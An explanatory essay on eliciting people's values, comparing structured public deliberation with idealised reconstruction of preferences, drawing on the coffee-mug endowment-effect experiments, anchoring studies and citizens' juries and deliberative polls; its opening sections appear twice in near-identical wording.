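# Public deliberation and idealised reconstruction as ways to find out what people value

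## What eliciting values means and why the question changes the answer

Eliciting values means finding out what people care about so that someone else can act on it. A government agency does this when it asks residents what a cleaner lake would be worth to them. An employer does it, or should, when choosing a pension plan for staff, and so does a company when writing rules for an AI system that strangers will use. These decision-makers can run surveys, study what people buy, or bring people together and ask them. Whichever method they use, people often give different answers to questions that differ only in wording, order or setting, and the decision-maker then has to decide which answers count.

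### The price of a coffee mug

The best-known illustration involves coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. The sellers received a mug and said whether they would give it up at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. The choosers received nothing at the start and said whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each price. The buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

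Sellers and choosers faced the same decision in material terms, because members of both groups went home with either a mug or a sum of money and nobody had to spend anything. Yet the sellers valued the mug at more than twice the choosers' figure. Ignorance of the shop price does not explain the gap, which reappeared when the experimenters left the price tags on and repeated the exercise with 117 students at another university ($7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers). Confusion about the procedure also seems an unlikely cause, because median buying and selling prices matched in a companion experiment where students traded tokens with a fixed cash value under the same rules. The experimenters concluded that people are reluctant to part with what they own, which economists call the endowment effect.

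Now suppose that a university has lost its students' mugs and wants to compensate them at their own valuation. Does it owe $7.12 or $3.12 for each mug? Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the experiment to argue that the discrepancy doesn't show which figure is wrong. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to double what you think it is worth, so something has gone wrong. But the sellers may have exaggerated a trivial loss, or the choosers may have failed to imagine what having the mug would be like. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, also allows that neither figure may reflect what people really value, or that both may, each in its own setting.

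Averaging the two prices would give $5.12, but the only reason to choose that figure is that it lies in the middle. Estimating how much selling inflates a valuation and correcting for it would be easier to defend, but the evidence for this approach is discouraging. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) asked 4,000 American adults both to buy and to sell lottery tickets. They found the usual gap between buying and selling prices, but a person's selling price was almost no help in predicting the same person's buying price. If both prices were distorted readings of one underlying figure, people who asked for more when selling should also have offered more when buying. The result might be weaker for a more familiar object, such as a mug.

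Some inconsistencies do have a right answer. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and it seems safe to call that a mistake, since anyone buying a fixed quantity of the same electricity would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs independently of what the customer thinks of them, but there is no such ranking for choosing between a mug and $5.

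### Terms

Here, a *preference* is a person's ranking of options, all things considered. A *value* is a standard by which she judges options, such as fairness or safety. One value may support several preferences. For example, a parent who cares about safety may prefer a heavier car and also a lower speed limit. The dollar figures in the mug experiment are valuations, which express preferences between a mug and various sums of money. We can learn little from them about values in this sense, so a decision-maker who wants to know why people care about something will need to ask for more than a price.

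A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes the answer without changing the options. One example is whether people are asked to sell or to choose. Preferences are *coherent* when they do not contradict one another across equivalent descriptions, sets of options or times. For a group, coherence also requires that members' rankings produce no majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

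*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged and presented, including defaults, order and prominence. The standard example, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director cannot avoid influencing them, because some food has to go in the most prominent place. If she puts the fruit there to get people to eat more of it, but keeps the cake on sale, she has used a *nudge*, a change in choice architecture meant to steer choices while leaving every option open.

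### Two responses to inconsistent answers

One response is *structured deliberation*, a planned process in which selected people receive balanced information, hear opposing views, discuss them and then reach a judgement. The participants often form a *mini-public*, a small group chosen by lot within demographic quotas to deliberate on behalf of a larger population. Organisers treat the participants' considered judgements, and the reasons they give for them, as the evidence, and use first reactions to survey questions mainly as a baseline. The result has authority because real people reached it under fair conditions, so the organisers are answerable for who took part, what the briefing materials contained and whether people who did not take part have any reason to accept the outcome.

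The other response is *idealised reconstruction*, which means inferring what people would choose under better conditions without waiting for them to do so. Sunstein and Thaler, as Infante and colleagues quote them, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Behavioural economists who take this approach use observed choices as evidence but discount those they attribute to error. The aim is to make people better off by their own judgement, so authority is supposed to rest with the individual. But the individual has not made the reconstructed choice, so the analyst has to vouch for it. In the mug case, an analyst might dismiss the sellers' attachment as a distortion and settle on $3.12, whereas somebody organising a deliberation would ask sellers and choosers to explain themselves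 to each other.

### Revealing a preference or constructing one

How both responses look depends on what one thinks happens when a person answers a question. On one view, the person already had the preference, and the answer reveals it more or less accurately. Elicitation then measures a *latent preference*, a stable preference beneath the inconsistent choices. On the other view, people form many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*.

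The economist Charles Plott gave the most careful version of the measurement view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people choose erratically when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, feedback and a real stake in the outcome, their choices settle and express preferences that they had all along but had not yet worked out. Braga and Starmer (2005) explain what this would mean for surveys in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. Anomalies such as the mug prices would be errors in stated preferences, not evidence against the standard theory of choice, and the remedy would be to elicit preferences with more practice and clearer incentives.

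In the mug experiments, students who traded mugs in repeated markets, with money at stake from the first round, kept their buying and selling prices about as far apart in the last round as in the first. Plott himself, with Kathryn Zeiler, later argued that such gaps arise from subjects' misconceptions about the task and disappear under more careful procedures. FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their study, by Fehr and colleagues in 2015, in which the gap for mugs did not disappear. This result makes it hard to assume that practice will solve the problem, though one failed replication does not refute the hypothesis.

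People may not find their true preferences even when these exist by design. In the online experiment *Preference discovery* (2025), the experimenters assigned participants tastes for fictitious goods, so there was a correct ranking that participants could learn only by trying the goods. They learned most of their preferences but not all, and tried new goods less often as time went on. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. In their model, choices eventually stabilise, though not necessarily at true preferences, and people are least likely to learn their preferences for rare or expensive goods. Incomplete learning seems to me the main practical limit on Plott's idea.

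## What eliciting values means and why the question changes the answer

Eliciting values means finding out what people care about so that someone else can act on it. A government agency does this when it asks residents what a cleaner lake would be worth to them. An employer does it, or should, when choosing a pension plan for staff, and so does a company that writes rules for an AI system that strangers will use. These decision-makers can run surveys, study what people buy, or bring people together and ask them. With any of these methods, people often give different answers to questions that differ only in wording, order or setting, so the decision-maker has to decide which answers count.

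### The price of a coffee mug

The best-known illustration involves coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would give it up at each of a series of prices from nothing to $9.25. Choosers started without a mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

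Sellers and choosers faced the same decision in material terms, since everyone went home with either a mug or a sum of money and nobody had to spend anything. Yet the sellers valued the mug at more than twice what the choosers did. Ignorance of the shop price does not explain this, because the gap appeared again when the experimenters left the price tags on and repeated the exercise with 117 students at another university ($7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers). Confusion about the procedure also seems an unlikely cause, because when students in a companion experiment traded tokens with a fixed cash value under the same rules, the median buying and selling prices matched. The experimenters concluded that people are reluctant to part with what they own, a pattern economists call the endowment effect.

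Suppose that a university has lost its students' mugs and wants to compensate them at their own valuation. The experiment doesn't settle whether it owes them $7.12 or $3.12 a mug, a point Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Owning a mug is a poor reason to double what you think it is worth, so something has gone wrong, but this doesn't show which figure is mistaken. The sellers may have exaggerated a trivial loss, or the choosers may have failed to imagine what having the mug would be like. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, also allows that perhaps neither figure reflects what people really value, or that both do, each in its own setting.

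Splitting the difference would give $5.12, but the only reason to choose that figure is that it lies in the middle. A better idea is to measure how much selling inflates a valuation and correct for it, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023), 4,000 American adults put both a buying and a selling price on lottery tickets. The usual gap appeared, but a person's selling price was almost no help in predicting their buying price. If both prices were distorted readings of one underlying figure, people who asked a lot should also have offered a lot. The result might be weaker for a familiar object such as a mug.

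Some inconsistent choices do have a right answer. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers who sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it seems safe to call that a mistake, since anyone buying a fixed quantity of the same electricity would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by cost regardless of what the customer thinks of them, but there is no such independent ranking of a mug and $5.

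### Basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, all things considered. A *value* is a standard by which she judges options, such as fairness or safety. One value may support several preferences. For example, a parent who cares about safety may prefer both a heavier car and a lower speed limit. The dollar figures in the mug experiment are valuations, which express preferences between a mug and various sums of money, so a decision-maker who wants to know why people care about something will need to ask for more than a price.

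A *frame*, such as selling versus choosing, is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes the answer without changing the options. Preferences are *coherent* when they do not contradict one another across equivalent descriptions, sets of options or times. For a group's preferences to be coherent, its members' rankings must also produce no majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

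*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged and presented, including defaults, order and prominence. The standard example, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director cannot avoid influencing them, because some food has to go in the most prominent place. If she puts fruit there to get people to eat more of it, but still sells cake, she has used a *nudge*, which is a change in choice architecture meant to steer choices while leaving every option open.

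### Two responses to inconsistent answers

One response is *structured deliberation*, a planned process in which selected people receive balanced information, hear opposing views, discuss and then judge. The participants often form a *mini-public*, a small group that deliberates on behalf of a larger population and is usually chosen by lot within demographic quotas. Organisers treat the participants' considered judgements, and the reasons they give for them, as the evidence, and use first reactions to survey questions mainly as a baseline. The result has authority because real people reached it under fair conditions, so the organisers are answerable for who took part, what the briefing materials contained and whether people who did not take part have any reason to accept the outcome.

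The other response is *idealised reconstruction*, which means inferring what people would choose under better conditions. Sunstein and Thaler, as quoted by Infante and colleagues, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Behavioural economists who take this approach use observed choices as evidence but discount those they attribute to error. They place authority with the individual, since they aim to make people better off by their own judgement. But the person has not made the reconstructed choice, so the analyst has to vouch for it. In the mug case, an analyst might dismiss the sellers' attachment as a distortion and settle on $3.12, whereas somebody organising a deliberation would ask sellers and choosers to explain themselves to each other.

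### Revealing a preference or constructing one

How we understand both responses depends on what we think happens when a person answers a question. On one view, the person already had the preference, and the answer reveals it more or less accurately. Elicitation then measures a *latent preference*, a stable preference assumed to exist beneath the inconsistent choices. On the other view, people form many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*.

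The economist Charles Plott named a careful version of the measurement view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this hypothesis, people choose erratically when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, feedback and a real stake in the outcome, their choices settle down and come to express preferences they had not yet worked out. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain what this would mean for surveys. Anomalies such as the mug prices would be errors in stated preferences and would not contradict the standard theory of choice. The remedy would be better elicitation, with more practice and clearer incentives.

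The mug experiments offer some evidence on this. Students traded mugs in repeated markets, with money at stake, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about as large in the last round as in the first. Plott himself, with Kathryn Zeiler, later argued that such gaps arise from subjects' misconceptions about the task and disappear under more careful procedures. FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate their study, by Fehr and colleagues in 2015, in which the gap for mugs did not disappear. One failed replication does not refute the hypothesis, but it makes it hard to assume that practice will solve the problem.

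Even where a true preference exists by design, people may not find it. In the online experiment *Preference discovery* (2025), the experimenters assigned participants tastes for fictitious goods, so a correct ranking existed from the start. Participants eventually learned most but not all of their preferences, and they tried new goods less often over time. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which choices eventually stabilise, though not necessarily at true preferences, and learning is less likely for things that are rare or expensive. This is a serious practical limit on Plott's idea, because public decisions tend to be rare or expensive, and people don't get repeated practice at choices such as where to site a reservoir.

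Much of the case that people construct their preferences when asked began with experiments on gambles. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. As Oliver recounts, people tended to choose the gamble they were likelier to win but put a higher price on the other. A plausible explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but compare the gambles feature by feature when they choose. If so, neither task reveals a ranking that was already there. When Lichtenstein explained to respondents what they had done, most did not wish to change their answers. Oliver takes this, and the fact that the reversals run mostly in one direction, as signs that people mean their answers. The respondents' unwillingness to revise is the stronger evidence;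 the direction of the reversals supports his view less than he suggests, since a bias that everyone shares would also push answers the same way.

Constructed preferences can look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might commit them to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

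Ariely and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a student has no exact price in mind for an ordinary bottle of wine, only a range, say $5 to $30. If she is asked whether she would pay $25, she could answer either way, because $25 falls inside that range. If she happens to say yes, she then keeps her later prices consistent with that answer, valuing a rare bottle at more than $25, so her valuations are sensibly ordered but their level depends on how she happened to answer the first question.

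Lack of information about the product does not seem to be the cause. In another of their experiments, participants heard a 30-second screech through headphones, considered a hypothetical payment of either 10 or 50 cents for hearing it again, and then named the payment they would need to hear sounds of various lengths. They asked for more when the sound was longer, but those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The difference persisted even after they had heard the noise repeatedly.

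Public agencies face a similar problem. Ariely and colleagues cite a survey in which people were willing to pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. When the same person judges several quantities side by side, her answers vary far more with scale. An agency that asks about a single lake can therefore get a precise-looking figure that depends heavily on the choice to ask about only one.

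The usual size of these effects is less certain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds that arbitrary starting numbers have a large influence on later judgements on average, but a smaller influence, or none, when the number is random or when participants have incentives. The keyboard experiment had both features, so its threefold difference is probably not typical.

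According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and develop steadier ones with experience. *The Synthesis of Preference*, from marketing research, argues that the emphasis on construction may have gone too far and that inherent dispositions are everywhere. Even Daniel Kahneman, of the mug experiment, did not stay on one side. He rejected Plott's hypothesis but later endorsed Sunstein and Thaler's programme, which aims to keep people from straying from their "true" preferences, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Whether such preferences exist beneath inconsistent choices is a separate dispute.

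### Consistency, ownership and authority

Arguments about elicitation often treat three questions as one: whether a person's answers are consistent, whether they are her own, and whether they give a decision-maker the right to act.

Consistency is the easiest to check because an analyst needs only the answers, but it is weak evidence that people already had the preferences they report. The students whose social security numbers influenced what they would pay for keyboards still ranked the products in a sensible order. Ariely and colleagues point out that a shopper who remembered her earlier choices and stuck to them would never contradict herself, even if she had no preferences before she began.

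A person owns an answer if she would stand by it once she understood how she came to give it. The people who kept their reversed bets after Lichtenstein's explanation arguably own their answers, even though those answers are inconsistent. A student who learned that her offer for a keyboard tracked her social security number might well disown it. Asking people to reflect helps, but it isn't fully reliable. Oliver notes that smokers may say they want to quit because they think the interviewer wants to hear it. A person can also own a preference she has only just constructed. If she had no view on a reservoir until she spent a weekend hearing from engineers and farmers, her new preference may be more fully hers than an opinion she has repeated for years without examining it.

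Knowing what people value is also separate from having the authority to act on it. Infante and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman supports reconstructing people's preferences to measure their welfare but has serious reservations about nudging them. These positions are consistent, because an employer may know for certain that a worker would, on reflection, want to save more, and still lack the standing to arrange it for him. In other cases the right to act does not come from the person's own preferences. A government that nudges people to pay their taxes on time is not correcting a mistake about what they want, and it has to defend the policy by its openness and its accountability to voters.

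## How to run a structured deliberation with affected people

Before anyone meets, the organisers of a structured deliberation choose a question, recruit participants and record their answers to it. After the briefing and discussion, participants answer the question again, and the organisers report the totals and the reasons people gave.

The two best-known formats share most of these steps but end differently. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin first described in 1988, a random sample of 100 or more people privately fill in the same questionnaire before and after the event, and they don't have to agree. A citizens' jury is smaller, typically 12 to 25 people, and its members work towards joint recommendations. A citizens' assembly is in effect a larger jury.

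### Fixing the question

Two citizens' juries in Greater Manchester are a good example because the organisers documented nearly every choice they made. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) examined how much say patients should have over the use of their health records in research. The project board spent nine months wording the question for jurors. Jurors were asked to suppose that a National Health Service body wanted to link records from family doctors and hospitals, with names removed but a small risk that patients could still be identified. They could refuse, or they could allow the plan on one of three conditions: that the body publish what it was doing, that patients could also opt out, or that it use only the records of patients who opted in.

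The board also listed seven organisations that might want the records. By the end, all 17 members of the second jury would give access to NHS staff who decide which services to fund, but only one would give it to an insurance company setting premiums. A general question about sharing health data would have missed that difference. The organisers had first tested parts of the process on seven members of the public, and changed the design as a result.

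Some questions are too abstract to discuss without examples. When an American research team asked people whether society should ever limit medical decisions that go against the evidence, it wrote five case studies to go with the question, including one about choosing between a local hospital and a distant one with better results.

### Who gets a seat

Organisers can select participants by lot or choose people to speak for particular interests. People selected by lot mostly have no fixed position to defend, so they are freer to change their minds. Selection by lot also gives some basis for generalising to the population, though a weaker one than a truly random sample would, because people can decline. Stark, Thompson and Marston (2021), in *Public deliberation and policy design*, describe emailing 6,000 randomly chosen people in the Brisbane area. They registered 80 and ended up with 48. In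 Manchester, the organisers picked jurors from 355 eligible applicants, most of whom had answered an advertisement on a jobs website.

Quotas correct for some of the bias in who agrees to take part. Tully and colleagues set targets for gender, age, ethnicity and education, and matched the jurors' views on privacy to a national survey. Quotas on opinion matter because two people of the same age and education may disagree completely about the issue. Paying participants helps bring in people who could not otherwise spare the time, and a vague invitation helps avoid recruiting mostly enthusiasts. Recruiters for a set of Scottish juries on wind farms advertised "public conversations about environmental issues" without giving the exact topic.

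Choosing stakeholder representatives makes sense when a decision depends on knowledge that few people have. The organisers of *Public deliberation on health gain measures*, a project in Boston, aimed for 30 participants drawn from patients, caregivers, citizens, clinicians, and pharmacists or other allied health professionals. Drawing lots from the general public would probably have produced no pharmacists. But the organisers decide how many seats each interest gets, so a 20 to 10 vote in the group would be weak evidence of how opinion divides outside it. Representatives of organisations may also feel bound by their members' position, which makes them good at stating objections but less able to drop them. Organisers can combine the two approaches by drawing lots among the people a decision affects, such as patients with a certain disease, and calling the organisations as witnesses. They will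 still need other methods for people who cannot take part.

Selection by lot can leave small groups with few or no representatives. If a group makes up 4% of the population and the organisers fill 150 seats at random, they should expect about six members of the group, but roughly one draw in seven will produce three or fewer. If they then seat everyone at random in tables of ten, the chance that a given table has nobody from the group is 0.96 to the tenth power, or 0.66. People at about ten of the fifteen tables will therefore discuss the question without hearing from anyone in the group, and most of the group's members will be the only one at their table. A randomly selected jury of 17 has a one in two chance of including nobody from the group.

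One remedy is oversampling, which means giving the group more seats than its share of the population. With 15 of 150 seats, it could have a member at every table. In the poll, the organisers would then count each of those 15 people as 0.4 of a person (the group's 4% of the population divided by its 10% of the seats) and everybody else as slightly more than one. This restores the population's proportions and loses little precision. It works only for private answers, because nobody can reweight a conversation or a recommendation that the whole room drafted. In a jury, the extra seats therefore bring extra influence. That may be fair if the decision mainly affects the group, but the organisers should give that reason and should not call the jury a cross-section of the public.

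Another remedy is to hold separate sessions. *Perspectives of Vietnamese, Sudanese and South Sudanese immigrants on targeting migrant communities* reports on two two-day panels in the Australian state of Victoria about screening migrants for latent tuberculosis. In Michigan, organisers convened 47 groups with 519 people from minority and underserved communities to discuss priorities for health research, and *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* reports that participation was well distributed. People in such sessions can get to the point without first having to explain themselves to a majority. However, the results describe only that group, and everyone else can go on ignoring its arguments. A sensible compromise is to hold the separate session first and then have its members present their conclusions to the main event.

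### Polling, briefing and discussion

The opening questionnaire provides the baseline. Organisers should be able to match each person's first and last answers, because the totals alone can make it look as if the discussion made no difference. In the second Manchester jury, 14 of 17 members would let university researchers use the records at the start and 14 would at the end, but six people had changed their minds, three in each direction.

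Organisers need a control group as well as a baseline to separate the effect of the event from the effects of that week's news and of answering the same questionnaire twice. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, 526 delegates attended, and 1,101 people who did not attend filled in the opening questionnaire, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory projects. Of those who did not attend, 844 also completed the closing questionnaire, as did 523 of the delegates.

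In Manchester, witnesses did most of the briefing. On the first day, a family doctor explained what patient records contain and an official from the data protection regulator explained the law. The organisers asked both to keep to the facts. On the second day, a researcher argued for wider use of records, a campaigner argued for more patient control, and an ethicist gave arguments on both sides. The organisers told jurors which witnesses were advocates. An oversight panel from three national organisations reviewed the choice of witnesses and the impartial witnesses' slides, and had some of the material changed.

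The jurors spent over half of the three days deliberating. After each witness, they picked out the main points in small groups and corrected one another's misunderstandings. On the last day, they developed the case for and against giving access to each organisation that might want the records. Such exercises give quieter people something definite to contribute and require everyone to spend time on arguments they dislike.

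### Private answers and joint recommendations

A deliberative poll produces a distribution of individual opinions from a sample large enough to estimate roughly what the wider population might think under the same conditions. Participants don't have to sign anything, so they have less reason to give way for the sake of agreement. But its questionnaire can only record views on options that somebody thought of beforehand. A jury can invent a new option or attach conditions to an old one, and it gives the decision-maker a text that explains its reasoning. But a text everybody accepts may hide how many people accepted it reluctantly. The facilitator also has a good deal of influence over the text. In Manchester, the facilitator projected the draft report on a screen and edited it with the jurors until they agreed that it represented them fairly.

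The Manchester juries gave both kinds of answer, which differ slightly. In the first jury, eight of 17 members voted that the NHS should merely publish its plans, without giving patients a choice. All 17 then had to choose between opt-in and opt-out, and 16 chose opt-out. On its own, that vote makes the jury look nearly unanimous. In the final private questionnaire, which offered all the options together, 13 chose an opt-out and two chose publication alone. On day two, the second jury cast four votes against creating the records at all, but nobody chose that answer in the final questionnaire.

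Some jurors had changed their minds in between, and one said so. But breaking a question into successive votes can also affect the result, just as asking people to sell a mug, rather than to choose between the mug and money, affects the price they put on it. Organisers who want joint recommendations should therefore also collect each participant's private answer to the whole question at the end, and publish both.

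The Brisbane experiment allows a rough comparison between formats. Everyone watched the same webinars. Then 16 people met face to face, roughly as in a citizens' jury, and 27 discussed the proposals anonymously online. One proposal was to base the cost of registering a car on how far it travels. Support fell from 75% to zero in the face-to-face group and from 52% to 23% online, with 31% unsure. Talking in person may have exposed faults in the proposal that typed comments did not, or people may have found it awkward to be the last supporter in the room. The groups were small and participants had chosen their own format, so Stark and colleagues' figures cannot separate these explanations.

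Organisers also need to report the reasons behind vote totals, particularly when they want to learn about values and not just preferences. In Manchester, each juror could distribute three votes among the reasons the jury had listed, with no more than two for any one reason. The most popular argument for linking records was that fuller data would lead to better and cheaper care. Jurors who wanted an opt-out said it would keep the data representative, while those who wanted patients to opt in said the NHS would then have to explain the scheme to the public. Someone designing the scheme could partly satisfy both groups by pairing an opt-out with a serious information campaign, an option that would not have been apparent from the vote count alone.

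### What changes people's minds

Evidence from juries suggests that people change their minds more while learning about an issue than while discussing it. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer studied a jury of twelve on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road in Far North Queensland. They surveyed jurors at the start, after the information phase and at the end, and found that opinions had changed far more before the formal discussion than during it. They call this "deliberation within". Jurors who know that they will soon have to defend a position in front of others weigh the arguments in their own heads as they listen.

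The information phase of that jury came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion, so it might have had a greater effect because it was longer. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) could check this in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*. They analysed three Scottish juries, with 47 members in all, which considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms. Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had one under consideration and Aberfeldy had a large one in operation. Each jury spent one day on information and one on discussion, two or three weeks apart. Jurors completed questionnaires at the start and end of both days, so the researchers could also see how their answers changed during the break.

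On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, the average juror started at 2.64 and fell to −0.47 after the information phase on the first day. The average hardly moved during the break, then fell to −1.30 after the discussion. Information therefore accounted for about four fifths of the decline, but most of that came from the 14 jurors in Helensburgh. Their average dropped by 7 points on the first day, compared with about 2 in Coldstream and 1 in Aberfeldy. In Aberfeldy, jurors moved about as much during the break as on the first day.

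This doesn't mean organisers could replace the meeting with a posted booklet, because jurors spent much of the first day talking. They had to agree in groups on what to ask the witnesses. Thompson and colleagues also mention a 2011 Irish mini-public in which a control group that received the same information packs but did not meet changed its opinions less than the participants did.

A much larger American trial, funded by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, directly compared deliberation with reading alone (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015, *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*). The topic was whether society should ever limit medical decisions that go against the evidence. The researchers recruited 1,774 people in four parts of the United States and assigned them to a control group that only read the background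 material or to one of four kinds of deliberation. These ranged from a single two-hour meeting to a 20-hour citizens' panel spread over three days. In the end, 961 people deliberated, in 76 groups, and 377 only read.

Deliberation helped people learn slightly more than reading alone. On a seven-question test, the average score rose from 38% to 51% among those who deliberated and from 40% to 48% among those who only read. The difference in improvement is about a third of one question. Members of the 20-hour panel gained the most, 17 percentage points. AIR, the institute that ran the trial, reports that people gained similar amounts of knowledge regardless of race, ethnicity or education.

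Attitudes shifted less. On a five-point scale, the average rating for the importance of knowing the medical evidence rose from 4.4 to 4.5 among deliberators and stayed at 4.4 among readers. Deliberators also came to put slightly more weight on research relative to a doctor's knowledge of the patient (2.6 to 2.8, while readers went from 2.7 to 2.6). Only the 20-hour panel moved towards the stronger claim that evidence should come before patients' and doctors' preferences. No format significantly changed answers to the questions about hospitals. Yet participants gave average ratings of 3.0 to 3.4 out of 4 when asked how far the process had affected their opinions. Either opposite changes cancelled out in the averages, as they did in Manchester, or people overestimated how much their opinions had changed.

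Randomisation was imperfect because the organisers placed some late recruits in the control group, and they used weights to correct for the resulting differences. Still, the trial is the best evidence that meeting adds something to reading. It also illustrates why reasons matter. In the discussions of the hospital case, some people put medical results first and others cared more about respectful treatment close to home, but an official who looked only at the attitude scores would have concluded there was nothing to report.

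### Biased briefing

Because opinions move so much during the information phase, a slanted briefing is probably the most dangerous failure. It is also the hardest to detect, because it would produce a large shift on the first day, in the same direction at every table, but so would honest information about a subject that people had misunderstood. All three Scottish juries became less favourable to wind power after hearing the witnesses. The jurors may have discovered that the issue was more complicated than they had thought, or the opponents of wind farms may have been better speakers. Thompson and colleagues take the first view but accept that the witnesses may have had undue influence on jurors who knew little about the subject.

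The two Manchester juries heard the same witnesses, so comparing them shows how much the result depends on who sits on the jury, but not how much it depends on the briefing. A better test of the briefing would be to give randomly chosen tables different versions, each approved as fair by a mixed panel, and see whether they reached different conclusions. Without such a test, organisers have to rely on safeguards, such as putting people from both sides on the supervising board and publishing the materials. Tully and colleagues also asked jurors every day whether anyone had tried to influence them. Most said no, but one took the uneven quality of the presentations as a deliberate attempt at manipulation.

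### Domination and polarisation

In a discussion, confident speakers may win people over by confidence alone, and groups that start out leaning one way may end up leaning further. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) defines both problems in ways that organisers can apply to their own questionnaires. The definitions use a scale from 0 to 1 for each person's opinion, with 0.5 as neutral. Domination occurs when a group's average moves towards the starting average of its socially advantaged members, such as men, the better educated or the better off. Polarisation occurs when the average moves towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. The paper also measures homogenisation, a fall in the spread of opinions within the group. If a table starts with an average of 0.60, its male members start at 0.70, and the table finishes at 0.65, it shows both polarisation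 and domination. The men may have swayed the others by confidence alone, or they may have had the better argument, so organisers need results from many tables before they can conclude much from the pattern.

Sunstein has made the best-known case that group discussion normally polarises opinion. He and two colleagues tested this in Colorado, where 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*). Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also grew more alike. Using private questionnaires does not prevent polarisation, because even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie,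 2010, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*).

However, the Colorado groups were made up of like-minded people and lacked much of what organisers of a deliberative poll provide. Sunstein (2000) had already conceded in the *Yale Law Journal* that the groups in Fishkin's polls do not systematically polarise, which he attributed to their setting and briefing materials. Luskin and colleagues, including Fishkin, examined this with data from 21 deliberative polls. They treated each small group's opinion on each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601 cases. If social pressure were driving the changes in opinion, polarisation, domination and homogenisation should each have appeared in well over half of the cases. They found that none of the three was routine or strong.

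They also argue that movement towards an extreme isn't always a distortion. People who know little about an issue often choose the middle of the scale, and may move away from it for good reasons once they learn more. Their argument is right in principle, but it makes the definitions less useful for judging a particular group, because nobody knows where its members would end up with unlimited time and information. Averages can mislead in other ways. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively accepting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting pattern.

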